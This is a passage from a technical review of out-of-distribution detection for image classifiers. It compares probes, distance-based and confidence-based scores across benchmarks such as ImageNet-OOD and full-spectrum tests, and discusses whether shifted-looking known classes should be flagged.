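A supervised *probe* can test whether the features contain a difference that ordinary detectors fail to use. The researcher labels features from familiar and unfamiliar pictures and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups. If the probe succeeds on new pictures from the same sources, the features must contain some usable difference. A working detector could not be trained this way, because it would need examples of the unfamiliar pictures in advance.

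Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to features from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Even with labelled examples, the probes could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, and for DINOv2 ViT-G/14 it was still more than 5 points of AUROC.

A linear probe can miss differences that another score would find, so "irreducible" is too strong. Suppose familiar pictures have a single feature with values between −1 and 1, while unfamiliar pictures have values of −3 or 3 equally often. A linear probe can only rank the pictures by this value, in ascending or descending order, and its AUROC is 50% either way, but distance from zero separates them perfectly. The probe's result is good evidence that some information is missing, but it doesn't limit how well other scores can do.

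There was also a large gap between the probes and the Mahalanobis detector, which is fitted only to familiar pictures. To find out why, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and measured the Mahalanobis distance using only those.

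This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the probe. The features therefore contained much of the information the detector needed, but differences in irrelevant directions obscured it.

The useful directions depended on the unfamiliar data. With ViT-S/16, one of the vision transformers, keeping the top 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD made ImageNet-OOD easier to detect but made Textures and iNaturalist harder. An engineer can't choose the right directions in advance without knowing what unfamiliar pictures will arrive.

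Other evidence suggests that the classifier's features lack the information needed to tell new classes from known ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. In a plot of the two main directions, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

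Li and colleagues conclude that the network had not learned the features needed to tell cats from dogs. This is plausible, because fur alone would be enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the feature space, and their ImageNet results show that a Mahalanobis detector can miss information the features contain. Training a probe to tell cats from dogs using the network's features would test the conclusion more directly.

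*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes a theoretical case that training can remove information entirely. It considers datasets from a single domain, such as one kind of medical image. If every training picture is a chest X-ray, a feature that identifies chest X-rays doesn't help to separate one diagnosis from another. The paper proves, for an idealised form of training, that

I(x_d; z) = 0

Here x_d is the information about the domain, z is the network's features and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. Such a network could confidently diagnose a handwritten digit, because nothing in its features would indicate that the picture wasn't an X-ray. The paper reports an FPR95 of 53% on MNIST as an example of this failure.

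If the features contained no information about the difference, the detector would accept unfamiliar pictures as often as familiar ones, and FPR95 would be 95%. The measured 53% therefore suggests that real networks lose only part of this information, and the paper extends its theory to partial collapse. The paper also reports that adding features from a pretrained network fixes the problem, which agrees with Pearce and colleagues' finding that pretraining largely removed overlap between unrelated datasets.

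### Why familiar pictures can't show where to look

An invented example illustrates the effect of irrelevant directions. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar pictures. On pictures from an unseen class, the features have the same distribution, except that one has a mean of 2.

Someone who knew which feature to use could rank pictures by it alone. The difference in that feature between a random unseen picture and a random familiar one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so AUROC would be about 92%.

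A distance-based detector adds up the squares of all 100 features, giving that feature no extra weight. The sum averages 100 for familiar pictures and 104 for unseen ones, but it varies by about 14 or 15 from picture to picture in both groups, so the AUROC is only about 58%. A larger set of familiar pictures wouldn't help, because nothing in them distinguishes that feature from the other 99.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves a general version of this point. Let Δ be the difference between the average features of unfamiliar and familiar pictures, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. If both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the success of a Mahalanobis detector depends on Δ only through

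Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

This is the squared distance between the two averages, measured relative to the normal variation in each direction. In the example it is 4, and it would still be 4 if the shift were in any of the other 99 features. A detector trained only on familiar pictures cannot learn which direction matters, as a supervised probe can.

The theorem concerns distance-based detectors. MSP, max-logit and energy, by contrast, give more weight to the directions of the class vectors, but training sets those directions to separate the known classes from one another. They help detect a new class only if it happens to differ from the known classes along those directions.

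Balachandran defines the *decodability gap* as the difference in AUROC between a supervised probe and the best detector that works without labels. In 19 tests on images, documents and text, the probe had an AUROC of 87% to 100%. The gap was 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and about 2 to 10 points for most near-distribution data. It reached 28.7 points for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the hardest case.

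These gaps are not like-for-like comparisons, because the probe used 77 numbers describing how a network's output changes when random parts of the network are switched off, while two of the three detectors used the network's ordinary features. In one test, a detector beat the probe by 2.1 points.

A second set of results gives a cleaner comparison, because the probe and the detectors all used the same image features. Balachandran fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The table shows some of the AUROCs. The fourth column gives the better of a Mahalanobis and a nearest-neighbour detector.

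| Known classes and network | Unfamiliar pictures | Supervised probe | Best detector without labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 94.2% | 92.6% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 97.1% | 97.0% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.5% | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | MNIST digits | 100.0% | 75.3% | 24.7 |
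| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | STL-10 | 100.0% | 80.3% | 19.7 |

The CIFAR-100 ResNet-50's features separated CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 pictures well, but neither detector distinguished them, mostly because the detectors did not use this information. For both CIFAR-10 networks, the detectors already used nearly all the information that the probe could extract.

The gap can also be large for far-distribution pictures, as the MNIST row shows. An earlier version of the paper reported that the gap grows as unfamiliar data get closer to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and a measure of distance. Balachandran retracted this claim because the distance measure was itself a detector's score, and a low score automatically makes the gap larger. With an independent measure of distance, the correlation was −0.035.

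A probe can succeed without detecting new classes, as the last row shows. STL-10 is another collection of small photographs, and nine of its ten classes are also in CIFAR-10. The probe still separated the two collections perfectly, so it must have relied mostly on differences in how the pictures look. It is less likely to have done so in the first four rows, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same parent collection.

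The first four rows may also be optimistic because ImageNet includes many kinds of animals and vehicles, so these networks had probably learned about some of the "unseen" CIFAR classes before fine-tuning. The features of a network trained only on CIFAR-10 might contain less information about those classes.

### Classes that were not really unseen

A detector sometimes accepts a supposedly new class because the network was trained on it. Balachandran found this with a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as an unseen class, but the network had been trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents, so accepting them was correct. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the same detector had an AUROC of 91.1%.

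If a supposedly unseen class was in the training data, a supervised probe can separate it almost perfectly because the network learned to recognise it. Detectors that don't use labels do badly, because the class is part of the data they treat as familiar. Balachandran's test therefore reports a possible leak when the probe's AUROC is at least 95% and the best detector's is below 65%.

Balachandran checked the test on 20 cases with a deliberate leak and 32 without one, all built from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test caught 18 of the 20 leaks and raised one false alarm. Both misses involved CIFAR-10's cat class, which the detectors ranked as fairly unusual even when their familiar data included cats.

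In 20 of the cases without a leak, Balachandran kept the network and class the same but removed that class from the detector's familiar data. The best detector's AUROC rose from between 25% and 78% with the leak to between 81% and 100% without it. This comparison is stronger evidence of a leak than the fixed thresholds are, because only the detector's familiar data changed.

The 52 cases came from only four networks, which makes the success rates less certain. The test did poorly on the original document example when it used the network's ordinary features, reporting a leak in only two of five runs. It worked much better with the 77-number description that the original detector used.

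Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets. The test flagged a possible leak in only one, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. This was a false alarm, since the detectors' familiar data contained no CIFAR-10 pictures. The pairing is hard because many of CIFAR-10's broad classes resemble several of CIFAR-100's narrower ones. This kind of leak is therefore unlikely to explain why detectors do badly on near-distribution CIFAR data, though the audit did not cover the ImageNet benchmarks.

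## How do the scores react to a known class that looks different?

A blurred photograph of a dog, or a drawing of one, usually gets a lower confidence-based score than a clear photograph, often low enough to fall below pictures of unseen classes. In one ImageNet test, MSP ranked a picture of an unseen class as more familiar than a painting, toy or other rendition of a known class in 52% of pairs, and energy did so in 61%.

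### Why a new look lowers the score

Confidence-based detectors respond to missing familiar patterns, whatever the cause. A feature that responds strongly to a sharp muzzle will respond less to a blurred one, and a pencil drawing may have no fur texture at all. Weaker responses shorten the feature vector and so lower the logits, as with Kang and colleagues' rotated digits and noisy photographs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* similarly reports shorter features for birds pasted onto new backgrounds than for the original photographs. That comparison is indirect, because it used an extra layer that reduced the features to two dimensions.

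MSP can hide part of this drop. When one class's logit is far above the others, its softmax probability is close to 1, and the gap can shrink a good deal before that probability changes much. In the invented logits below, blurring halves every logit of the dog picture, and the fox is an unseen class.

| Picture | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | MSP | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | 20, 8, 6 | 0.99999 | 20 | 20.00 |
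| Blurred dog | 10, 4, 3 | 0.997 | 10 | 10.00 |
| Fox | 13, 10, 5 | 0.952 | 13 | 13.05 |

An MSP threshold of 0.96 accepts both dogs and flags the fox. No max-logit or energy threshold can do this, because the fox scores higher than the blurred dog on both measures. But MSP could also fail under stronger blur. If the blur cut the dog's original logits to a tenth, the dog's MSP would fall to 0.65, well below the fox's.

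This explanation of why the scores differ is inferred from the softmax formula, but at least one photograph fits it. In their work on *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues took a picture of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with almost 100% confidence. MSP, energy and two newer scores, ViM and ReAct, all ranked it above 99% of their unseen-class pictures. When they zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier still gave the right answer with 98% confidence, and the picture's MSP was higher than that of 95.3% of the unseen-class pictures. Its energy score was higher than that of only 83.7% of them, and its ViM and ReAct scores were each higher than those of fewer than 62%.

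With a threshold that flagged 90% of the unseen-class pictures, an MSP detector would accept the zoomed ostrich and an energy detector would flag it. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the point, but larger tests show the same difference.

### Handwritten digits and house numbers

Standard tests can't show how the scores react to a known class that looks different, because all their images of known classes come from the same source as the training data. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed adding images of known classes with a changed appearance and counting them as in-distribution. They built three benchmarks this way, for digits, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

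For the digits, they trained LeNet-5 on MNIST. The familiar test images were 10,000 MNIST digits, 26,032 photographed house numbers and 9,298 digits from USPS, another handwriting collection. One of the unseen sets was notMNIST, which contains letters in various typefaces on backgrounds much like MNIST's.

When only MNIST counted as familiar, MSP had an AUROC of 88.8% against notMNIST. Counting the other digits as familiar too reduced the AUROC to 32.5% and raised FPR95 from 43.1% to 99.97%, so a threshold low enough to accept 95% of all the digits also accepted almost every letter.

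The pooled AUROC hides an even worse result. MNIST supplies only 22% of the familiar pictures, and the AUROC for the pool is an average weighted by the number of pictures. If a is the AUROC for the house numbers and USPS digits alone, and the classifier was the same in both tests, then

0.22 × 88.8% + 0.78 × a = 32.5%

so a is about 17%. In roughly five pairs out of six, the letter scored as more familiar than the changed-looking digit.

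An AUROC this far below 50% means that the score ranks the pictures fairly consistently, but in the opposite order to the one the test requires. Reversing the score wouldn't produce a useful detector, because it would then flag ordinary MNIST digits, which tend to score highest. The result also depends on the test's definition of familiar. If the aim were to flag digits in an unusual style, their low scores would be correct.

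### What image statistics can do alone

Yang, Zhou and Liu also tried a detector that uses almost no information about what a picture shows. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style, such as contrast and texture. A mixture of three Gaussians, fitted to the training pictures, then measures how unusual these statistics are. They developed the detector as one component of a new score, and their method fine-tunes the network to make the statistics more distinctive.

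In the ordinary MNIST test, this detector had an AUROC of 99.8% against notMNIST and at least 99.9% against clothing, textures, scenes and two sets of object photographs. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly on this test without being able to distinguish digits from letters. In the full-spectrum version, this detector averaged only 70.3% on near-distribution pictures and 72.6% on far ones.

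Yang, Zhou and Liu conclude that existing detectors rely too heavily on covariate shift. The first result shows that a detector could succeed this way on MNIST, but it doesn't show that MSP does. The first-layer statistics did much better than MSP in the full-spectrum test, where MSP averaged 36.1% on near pictures and 54.9% on far ones, so MSP's failure must involve more than sensitivity to those statistics. Perhaps the network had learned to recognise only white handwriting on a black background, so the features it needed were weak or absent in most house numbers.

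Different layers seem to respond to the two kinds of shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compares the strongest activation in each block of a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. The early blocks responded to pictures of the other six classes much as they did to known classes, and differences appeared only in later blocks. House numbers produced very different activations in the early blocks, but some of these differences shrank in later blocks, and confidence-based scores are computed only from the network's final output.

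### Objects and chest X-rays

The drop was smaller for everyday objects. This benchmark adds two sets of familiar pictures to CIFAR-10: a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and 10,000 photographs of the same ten categories from the larger ImageNet collection. MSP had an average AUROC of 71.6% on near pictures and 72.3% on far ones, while Energy had 65.9% and 67.0%. In OpenOOD's ordinary CIFAR-10 test, both had AUROCs close to 88% on near pictures and 91% on far ones. The networks and some of the far sets differed, so the size of the drop is approximate, but the gap between MSP and Energy fits the idea that saturation makes MSP less sensitive to small changes.

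Corrupting the unseen classes as well made them slightly easier to detect. MSP's AUROC rose from 70.2% against ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures to 74.1% against corrupted ones. Covariate shift can therefore improve detection when it affects pictures of unseen classes, even though the same kind of shift worsens it when it affects pictures of known classes.

The X-ray benchmark simulates a hospital system that diagnoses COVID-19. Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a network on about 5,000 chest X-rays from one Spanish collection, then added 375 images from two other sources as examples of known classes that look different. The near-distribution images were CT scans and X-rays of bones. MSP had an AUROC of 11.3% against the CT scans, so the classifier was usually more confident about a CT scan than about a chest X-ray. Energy did almost as badly, at 13.1%.

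These are the most alarming figures of the three benchmarks, but they are hard to attribute to covariate shift. The paper gives no results for the same network without the added sources, so MSP may have done badly on CT scans even without them. The classifier also has only two classes, positive and negative, which limits what MSP can show. Energy's AUROC ranged from 13.1% on CT scans to 99.9% on handwritten digits, so its success depended heavily on the kind of unfamiliar image.

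### The same test on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues ran a full-spectrum test on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. They kept the unseen sets and the pretrained ResNet-50 from the standard test and added three kinds of familiar picture: 10,000 photographs from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over its corruption types and strengths; all of ImageNet-R; and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same 1,000 classes that differs mainly in how its makers sampled the pictures.

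The table shows AUROC for MSP, GradNorm and SHE, a score that compares a picture's features with those of training pictures.

| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Most of the roughly 40 methods tested lost more than 10 points on near pictures. The smallest loss was 6.7 points, for MOS, a training method that first sorts the classes into broader groups. MSP lost more than GradNorm and SHE on both near and far pictures, so covariate shift doesn't always affect MSP the least.

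The familiar pool contains 45,000 ordinary test pictures and 50,000 changed-looking ones, so the weighting used for the digits can also estimate MSP's AUROC on the changed-looking pictures alone. The estimate is about 47% against near pictures, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and about 61% against far ones.

The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on the ordinary test pictures to 54.4% on the full pool, which implies that it classified only about 35% of the changed-looking pictures correctly. The test therefore requires a detector to accept many pictures that the classifier gets wrong, which is the main reason researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept changed-looking pictures.

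### Testing class and appearance separately

A standard test can't measure how much a detector relies on appearance, because most unseen sets differ from the training data in both class and appearance. A detector could score better on such a set because it is better at detecting new classes, or only because it is better at detecting a new source of pictures.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate these explanations. They took unseen classes from ImageNet-21K because it shares ImageNet-1K's collection process. They removed living things and other ambiguous categories, which left 5,074 candidate classes, and narrowed these to 2,874 "sister" classes, which share a direct parent category with a known class. For the known class "microwave", the sisters include ovens, hot plates and coffee makers. They then compared example pictures by hand, spending about 26 hours choosing classes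 and removing mislabelled images. The finished set has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

They paired this set with ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, three sets of images that show known classes with a changed appearance. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes. The table gives AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the first three score columns, the known-class images come from these three sets and the unknown-class images come from ImageNet-OOD. In the last two, the known-class images are ordinary ImageNet photographs.

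| Score | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C against ImageNet-OOD | Ordinary against ImageNet-OOD | Ordinary against OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 46.4% | 48.0% | 55.5% | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Max-logit | 41.0% | 40.4% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| Energy | 39.9% | 38.9% | 51.5% | 79.9% | 87.6% |
| ViM | 31.8% | 35.9% | 46.4% | 79.8% | 88.9% |
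| ASH | 41.8% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 79.5% | 90.1% |

On renditions and sketches, every score did worse than the 50% expected from chance. MSP was closest to chance, while max-logit and energy ranked the unseen classes above the renditions in about 60% of pairs.

The last two columns suggest that some of the progress on ordinary benchmarks came from detecting changes in appearance. Against OpenImage-O, ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points and energy beat it by 3.0. Against ImageNet-OOD, energy's lead shrank to 0.1 points and ASH fell slightly behind MSP. The best of the nine scores tested, which compares the angles between features and class vectors, beat MSP by only 0.9 points.

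Yang and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to the removal of covariate shift. Among the pictures on which the scores disagreed most, they found that ViM tended to flag those that look like textures, and ASH tended to flag those that contain text. Both kinds seemed more common in OpenImage-O.

But ImageNet-OOD's sister classes also resemble the known ones in meaning, which makes it a near-distribution set, unlike OpenImage-O. OpenOOD found that newer scores gain little on near-distribution pictures in general. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the lost advantage comes from more similar classes and how much from more similar photography.

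### Comparing pictures at the same distance

A further experiment tries to account for overall similarity. Yang and colleagues measured how far each picture in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD lies from its closest match in ImageNet-1K. They used a network trained without labels on a different collection, so that the classifier's own features would not influence the distances. They divided each set into 100 groups of pictures at similar distances, calculated each group's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet pictures, and fitted a line to each set:

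AUROC = β × distance + α

Here a higher AUROC means that the detector flags the group more reliably, even when the group consists of renditions of known classes. The slope β measures how quickly detection improves with distance. The constant α measures how easily a score detects one kind of shift after accounting for distance.

For energy, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. Energy thus reacted more to a change of style than to a change of class. The intervals for ViM and ReAct were also clearly separated, while those for MSP overlapped.

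This is more direct evidence than the benchmark averages, but it depends on how the unlabelled network measures distance. If that network is less sensitive to style than the classifier, it could place a rendition closer to ImageNet than the classifier does. The constants are also the fitted lines' values at a distance of zero, so the gap at typical distances may be larger or smaller.

### Correct answers that the detector throws away

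Some pictures whose appearance has changed get low scores because the classifier can't recognise them, and flagging those may do little harm. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at pictures the classifier labelled correctly. They set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly labelled pictures it flagged.

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
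|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |

On ordinary photographs, MSP, max-logit and energy discarded about the same share of correct answers. On corrupted photographs, MSP discarded just over half of them and energy about two-thirds. An engineer who compared MSP and energy only on ordinary photographs would miss this difference.

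At this threshold, MSP flagged 75% of the unseen-class pictures but only 42% of the renditions that the classifier recognised, so renditions that the classifier got wrong must account for much of MSP's low overall AUROC on ImageNet-R (48.0%). ViM, by contrast, flagged a larger share of the correctly labelled corrupted pictures (85%) than of the unseen-class pictures it was supposed to catch.

### Detectors on an untrained network

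Yang and colleagues also tested the scores on five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights, using ImageNet photographs, unseen classes, renditions and strongly corrupted pictures. They argue that no picture is more familiar than another to an untrained network, so a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 50% on everything.

The detectors scored close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred photographs and to rate both noisy photographs and renditions as *more* familiar than clean photographs. Two other types of convolutional network gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them.

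Since the networks were untrained, these differences can only come from the pictures' basic statistics and the structure of the network. A plausible reason is that blur removes sharp edges, which weakens the signal passing through the layers, while noise adds sharp changes everywhere. The near-50% result on ImageNet-OOD suggests that its pictures don't differ from those in ImageNet-1K in any obvious statistical way.

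The experiment is weaker evidence about trained networks. Renditions tended to score as more familiar than photographs in an untrained network, but they score as much less familiar in a trained one. Training must therefore have reversed the effect, so the network's structure alone can't explain the low scores of paintings and toys. These scores fit better with the first explanation, that renditions lack patterns the network learned from photographs.

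### When the aim is to detect the change

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) also tests class and appearance separately, but treats a change of appearance as something to detect, because a driving system trained in daylight may become unreliable at night. Its benchmark uses ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for covariate shift, and the easy and hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark for semantic shift. The familiar set is always ordinary ImageNet pictures, so a high AUROC on ImageNet-R means the detector flags renditions well.

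| Score (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Easy unseen classes | Hard unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.6% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| Max-logit | 67.9% | 86.7% | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| Energy | 68.1% | 87.0% | 79.8% | 75.0% |

Replacing MSP with energy improved the detection of renditions by 6.5 points and of corrupted photographs by 3.4. It made no difference on the hard unseen classes and lowered the result on the easy ones by 0.4 points. ImageNet-OOD likewise shows that energy is more sensitive than MSP to how a picture looks but hardly any better at detecting new classes. It counts the extra sensitivity as a fault, while the other benchmark counts it as an improvement.

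Wang, Vaze and Han acknowledge that a good classifier should ideally cope with a change of appearance. They propose another measure, outlier-aware accuracy, which counts the cases where the system accepts a picture and names it correctly, or flags a shifted picture that the classifier would have mislabelled. Averaged over all thresholds, MSP scored 0.661, max-logit 0.658 and energy 0.655, so energy's advantage disappears once the measure takes the classifier's answer into account.

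Subtle changes are much harder to detect than a switch from photographs to paintings. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tests existing detectors on four shifted datasets, using features from the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The detectors did poorly on small covariate shifts and better on larger ones. On ImageNet-C, most had an AUROC of about 74% to 76%. An engineer therefore can't rely on these scores to accept every picture whose appearance has changed, or to flag every change.

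### Networks that have seen drawings before

The internet pictures and captions used to train networks such as CLIP probably include many drawings and blurred photographs, so a change of style might affect these networks less. The usual confidence-based score for CLIP, maximum concept matching (MCM), is MSP with class names in place of learned class weights. It compares a picture with the name of each known class, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest value.

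Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine CLIP-based detectors in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 unseen ones, dividing closely related classes between the two halves (Dalmatians, for example, are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are unseen). They then added pictures from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C to both halves.

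Unlike the earlier full-spectrum tests, which changed the appearance of only the known-class images, this test includes drawings of both known and unseen classes. Style alone is therefore a poor indicator of whether a class is known. In the earlier tests, a detector that flags anything unusual will confuse a drawing of a known class with a clean photograph of an unseen one.

All nine detectors did worse with the added pictures. MCM's AUROC fell from 74.3% to 68.8%, and the other losses ranged from 3.7 to 7.3 points. These losses are well below the 15 points that MSP lost on near pictures in OpenOOD. CLIP's broader training and the balanced design may each explain part of the difference, but the two tests don't separate their effects.

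The ranking of the detectors barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Noda and colleagues also report that detectors tuned on a few ordinary ImageNet pictures per class tended to lose more than those used without tuning. In the clearest comparison, two detectors used the same score, MCM. The one with fixed class descriptions lost 5.5 points, while the one whose descriptions were learned from 16 pictures per class by CoOp, a tuning method, lost 7.2. This suggests that even a little training can make a detector depend on how its training pictures look, although the detector that lost the most had no such tuning.

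CLIP did worse still on pictures from real monitoring systems. Noda and colleagues built one test from satellite images of different kinds of buildings and land use, some taken in later years. MCM had an AUROC of 52.8%, close to guessing. The change of year is unlikely to be the main cause, because CLIP without tuning correctly named only 20% of the known facilities even in images from the original period, and 23% in the later ones.

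Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They counted pictures from ObjectNet as familiar. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from odd angles, partly hidden or against cluttered backgrounds. Most of the CLIP-based detectors they compared did noticeably worse on these pictures than on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

Medical researchers have used the term "full-spectrum" with labels opposite to those in Yang, Zhou and Liu's benchmark. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts a known eye disease as out-of-distribution when the image comes from an ultra-widefield camera instead of a standard one. It reports that MCM tends to fail on such images. Under Yang, Zhou and Liu's labels, accepting them would be correct.

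## Should a familiar class with an unfamiliar look be flagged or classified?

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on chest X-rays from one scanner and then buys a different scanner. The new X-rays show the same diseases with different contrast. One engineer wants the detector to flag them all, because nobody has tested the classifier on the new scanner. Another engineer wants it to accept them, because every disease they show is already one of the classifier's classes. A doctor wants it to flag only the X-rays that the classifier gets wrong.

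Researchers have defended all three policies, and some argue that the right one depends on what the system is for. The hypothetical batch of 1,000 inputs below shows where the policies differ.

| Input | Number | Flag any shift | Flag only new classes | Flag errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classified correctly | 400 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary, misclassified | 100 | Accept | Accept | Flag |
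| Changed appearance, classified correctly | 150 | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Changed appearance, misclassified | 150 | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Unseen class | 200 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

A detector that carried out each policy perfectly would give these totals:

| | Flag any shift | Flag only new classes | Flag errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 400 | 550 | 550 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 250 | 0 |
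| Inputs flagged | 500 | 200 | 450 |
| Share of flagged inputs from unseen classes | 40% | 100% | 44% |

Flagging errors gives the most reliable answers. Flagging only new classes lets 250 wrong answers through, but it is the best policy for collecting examples of new classes, because nothing else is flagged.

Flagging any shift and flagging only new classes differ only in how they treat the 300 changed-looking inputs. Flagging these prevents 150 wrong answers and discards 150 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a discarded right one. If the classifier gets a share *a* of such inputs right, flagging them all is better when

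cost of a wrong answer / cost of a discarded right answer > a / (1 − a)

### Flag anything that has changed

The main argument for flagging any shift is that a classifier's test results are weak evidence of how well it will perform on inputs unlike those in the test. Hsu and colleagues point out that new classes and known classes with an unfamiliar look can both cause serious failures, often without any visible error. In *Generalized ODIN*, they propose handling both with a single variable that records whether a picture came from the training distribution.

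Their network has two output branches, hₖ(x) and g(x), and computes each logit by division:

zₖ = hₖ(x) / g(x)

The branch g is meant to behave like the probability that the picture is familiar, and hₖ like the probability that it is both familiar and of class k. The detector uses either g or the largest hₖ as its score. Training uses only the ordinary class labels, so nothing forces the branches to behave this way, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge.

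They tested the method on DomainNet, which has pictures of 345 classes of object in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes and used the other 172 as unseen classes. The table shows AUROC for MSP and for the variant of their method they found most robust. A high value means the detector flags the pictures well, including pictures of known classes.

| Unfamiliar pictures | What changed | MSP | Generalized ODIN |
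|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of unseen classes | Class | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of known classes | Appearance | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches of unseen classes | Both | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| Quick drawings of known classes | Appearance | 78.8% | 96.9% |
| Quick drawings of unseen classes | Both | 80.5% | 97.4% |

The method was much better than MSP at detecting drawings but worse at detecting new classes in ordinary photographs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, it accepted 17% of quick drawings of known classes and 86% of photographs of new classes. A detector designed to flag both kinds of shift can therefore flag mostly changes in appearance.

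Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, also want confidence to fall under either kind of shift, but they measure the two separately. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and the classifier's softmax output. It is zero when the classifier has no preference and grows as the output becomes more uneven. For K classes it equals

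log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z̄ − log K

where z̄ is the average logit. The first term is the energy score, which lies between the max-logit and the max-logit plus log K. The divergence therefore lies between U − log K and U, where

U = maxₖ zₖ − z̄

For logits of 10, 7 and 6, U is 2.33 and the divergence is 1.30. If the last layer has no constants, U splits into two factors:

U = r × (maxₖ |wₖ| cos θₖ − average of |wₖ| cos θₖ)

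Tian and colleagues use the feature length r to measure covariate shift, because they expect a changed appearance to weaken the network's activations. They use the bracketed term to measure semantic shift, because the highest-scoring class should stand out less when the true class is new.

A short feature vector doesn't show whether an image comes from a new scanner or shows a new disease, because both kinds of shift can shorten features. Vaze and colleagues found shorter features for unseen classes on CIFAR-10.

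Their argument that confidence should be low under any shift is also questionable. They connect it to calibration, but by their own definition, a calibrated classifier's confidence should equal its accuracy. If a classifier still gets 80% of brightened pictures right, its confidence on them should be 80%, which may be high enough to accept them.

The argument for flagging a changed appearance is stronger when the change can indicate a system failure, as Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) note of some specialised imaging systems in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*. An operator would want to know about a failing sensor even if the classifier were still giving correct answers.

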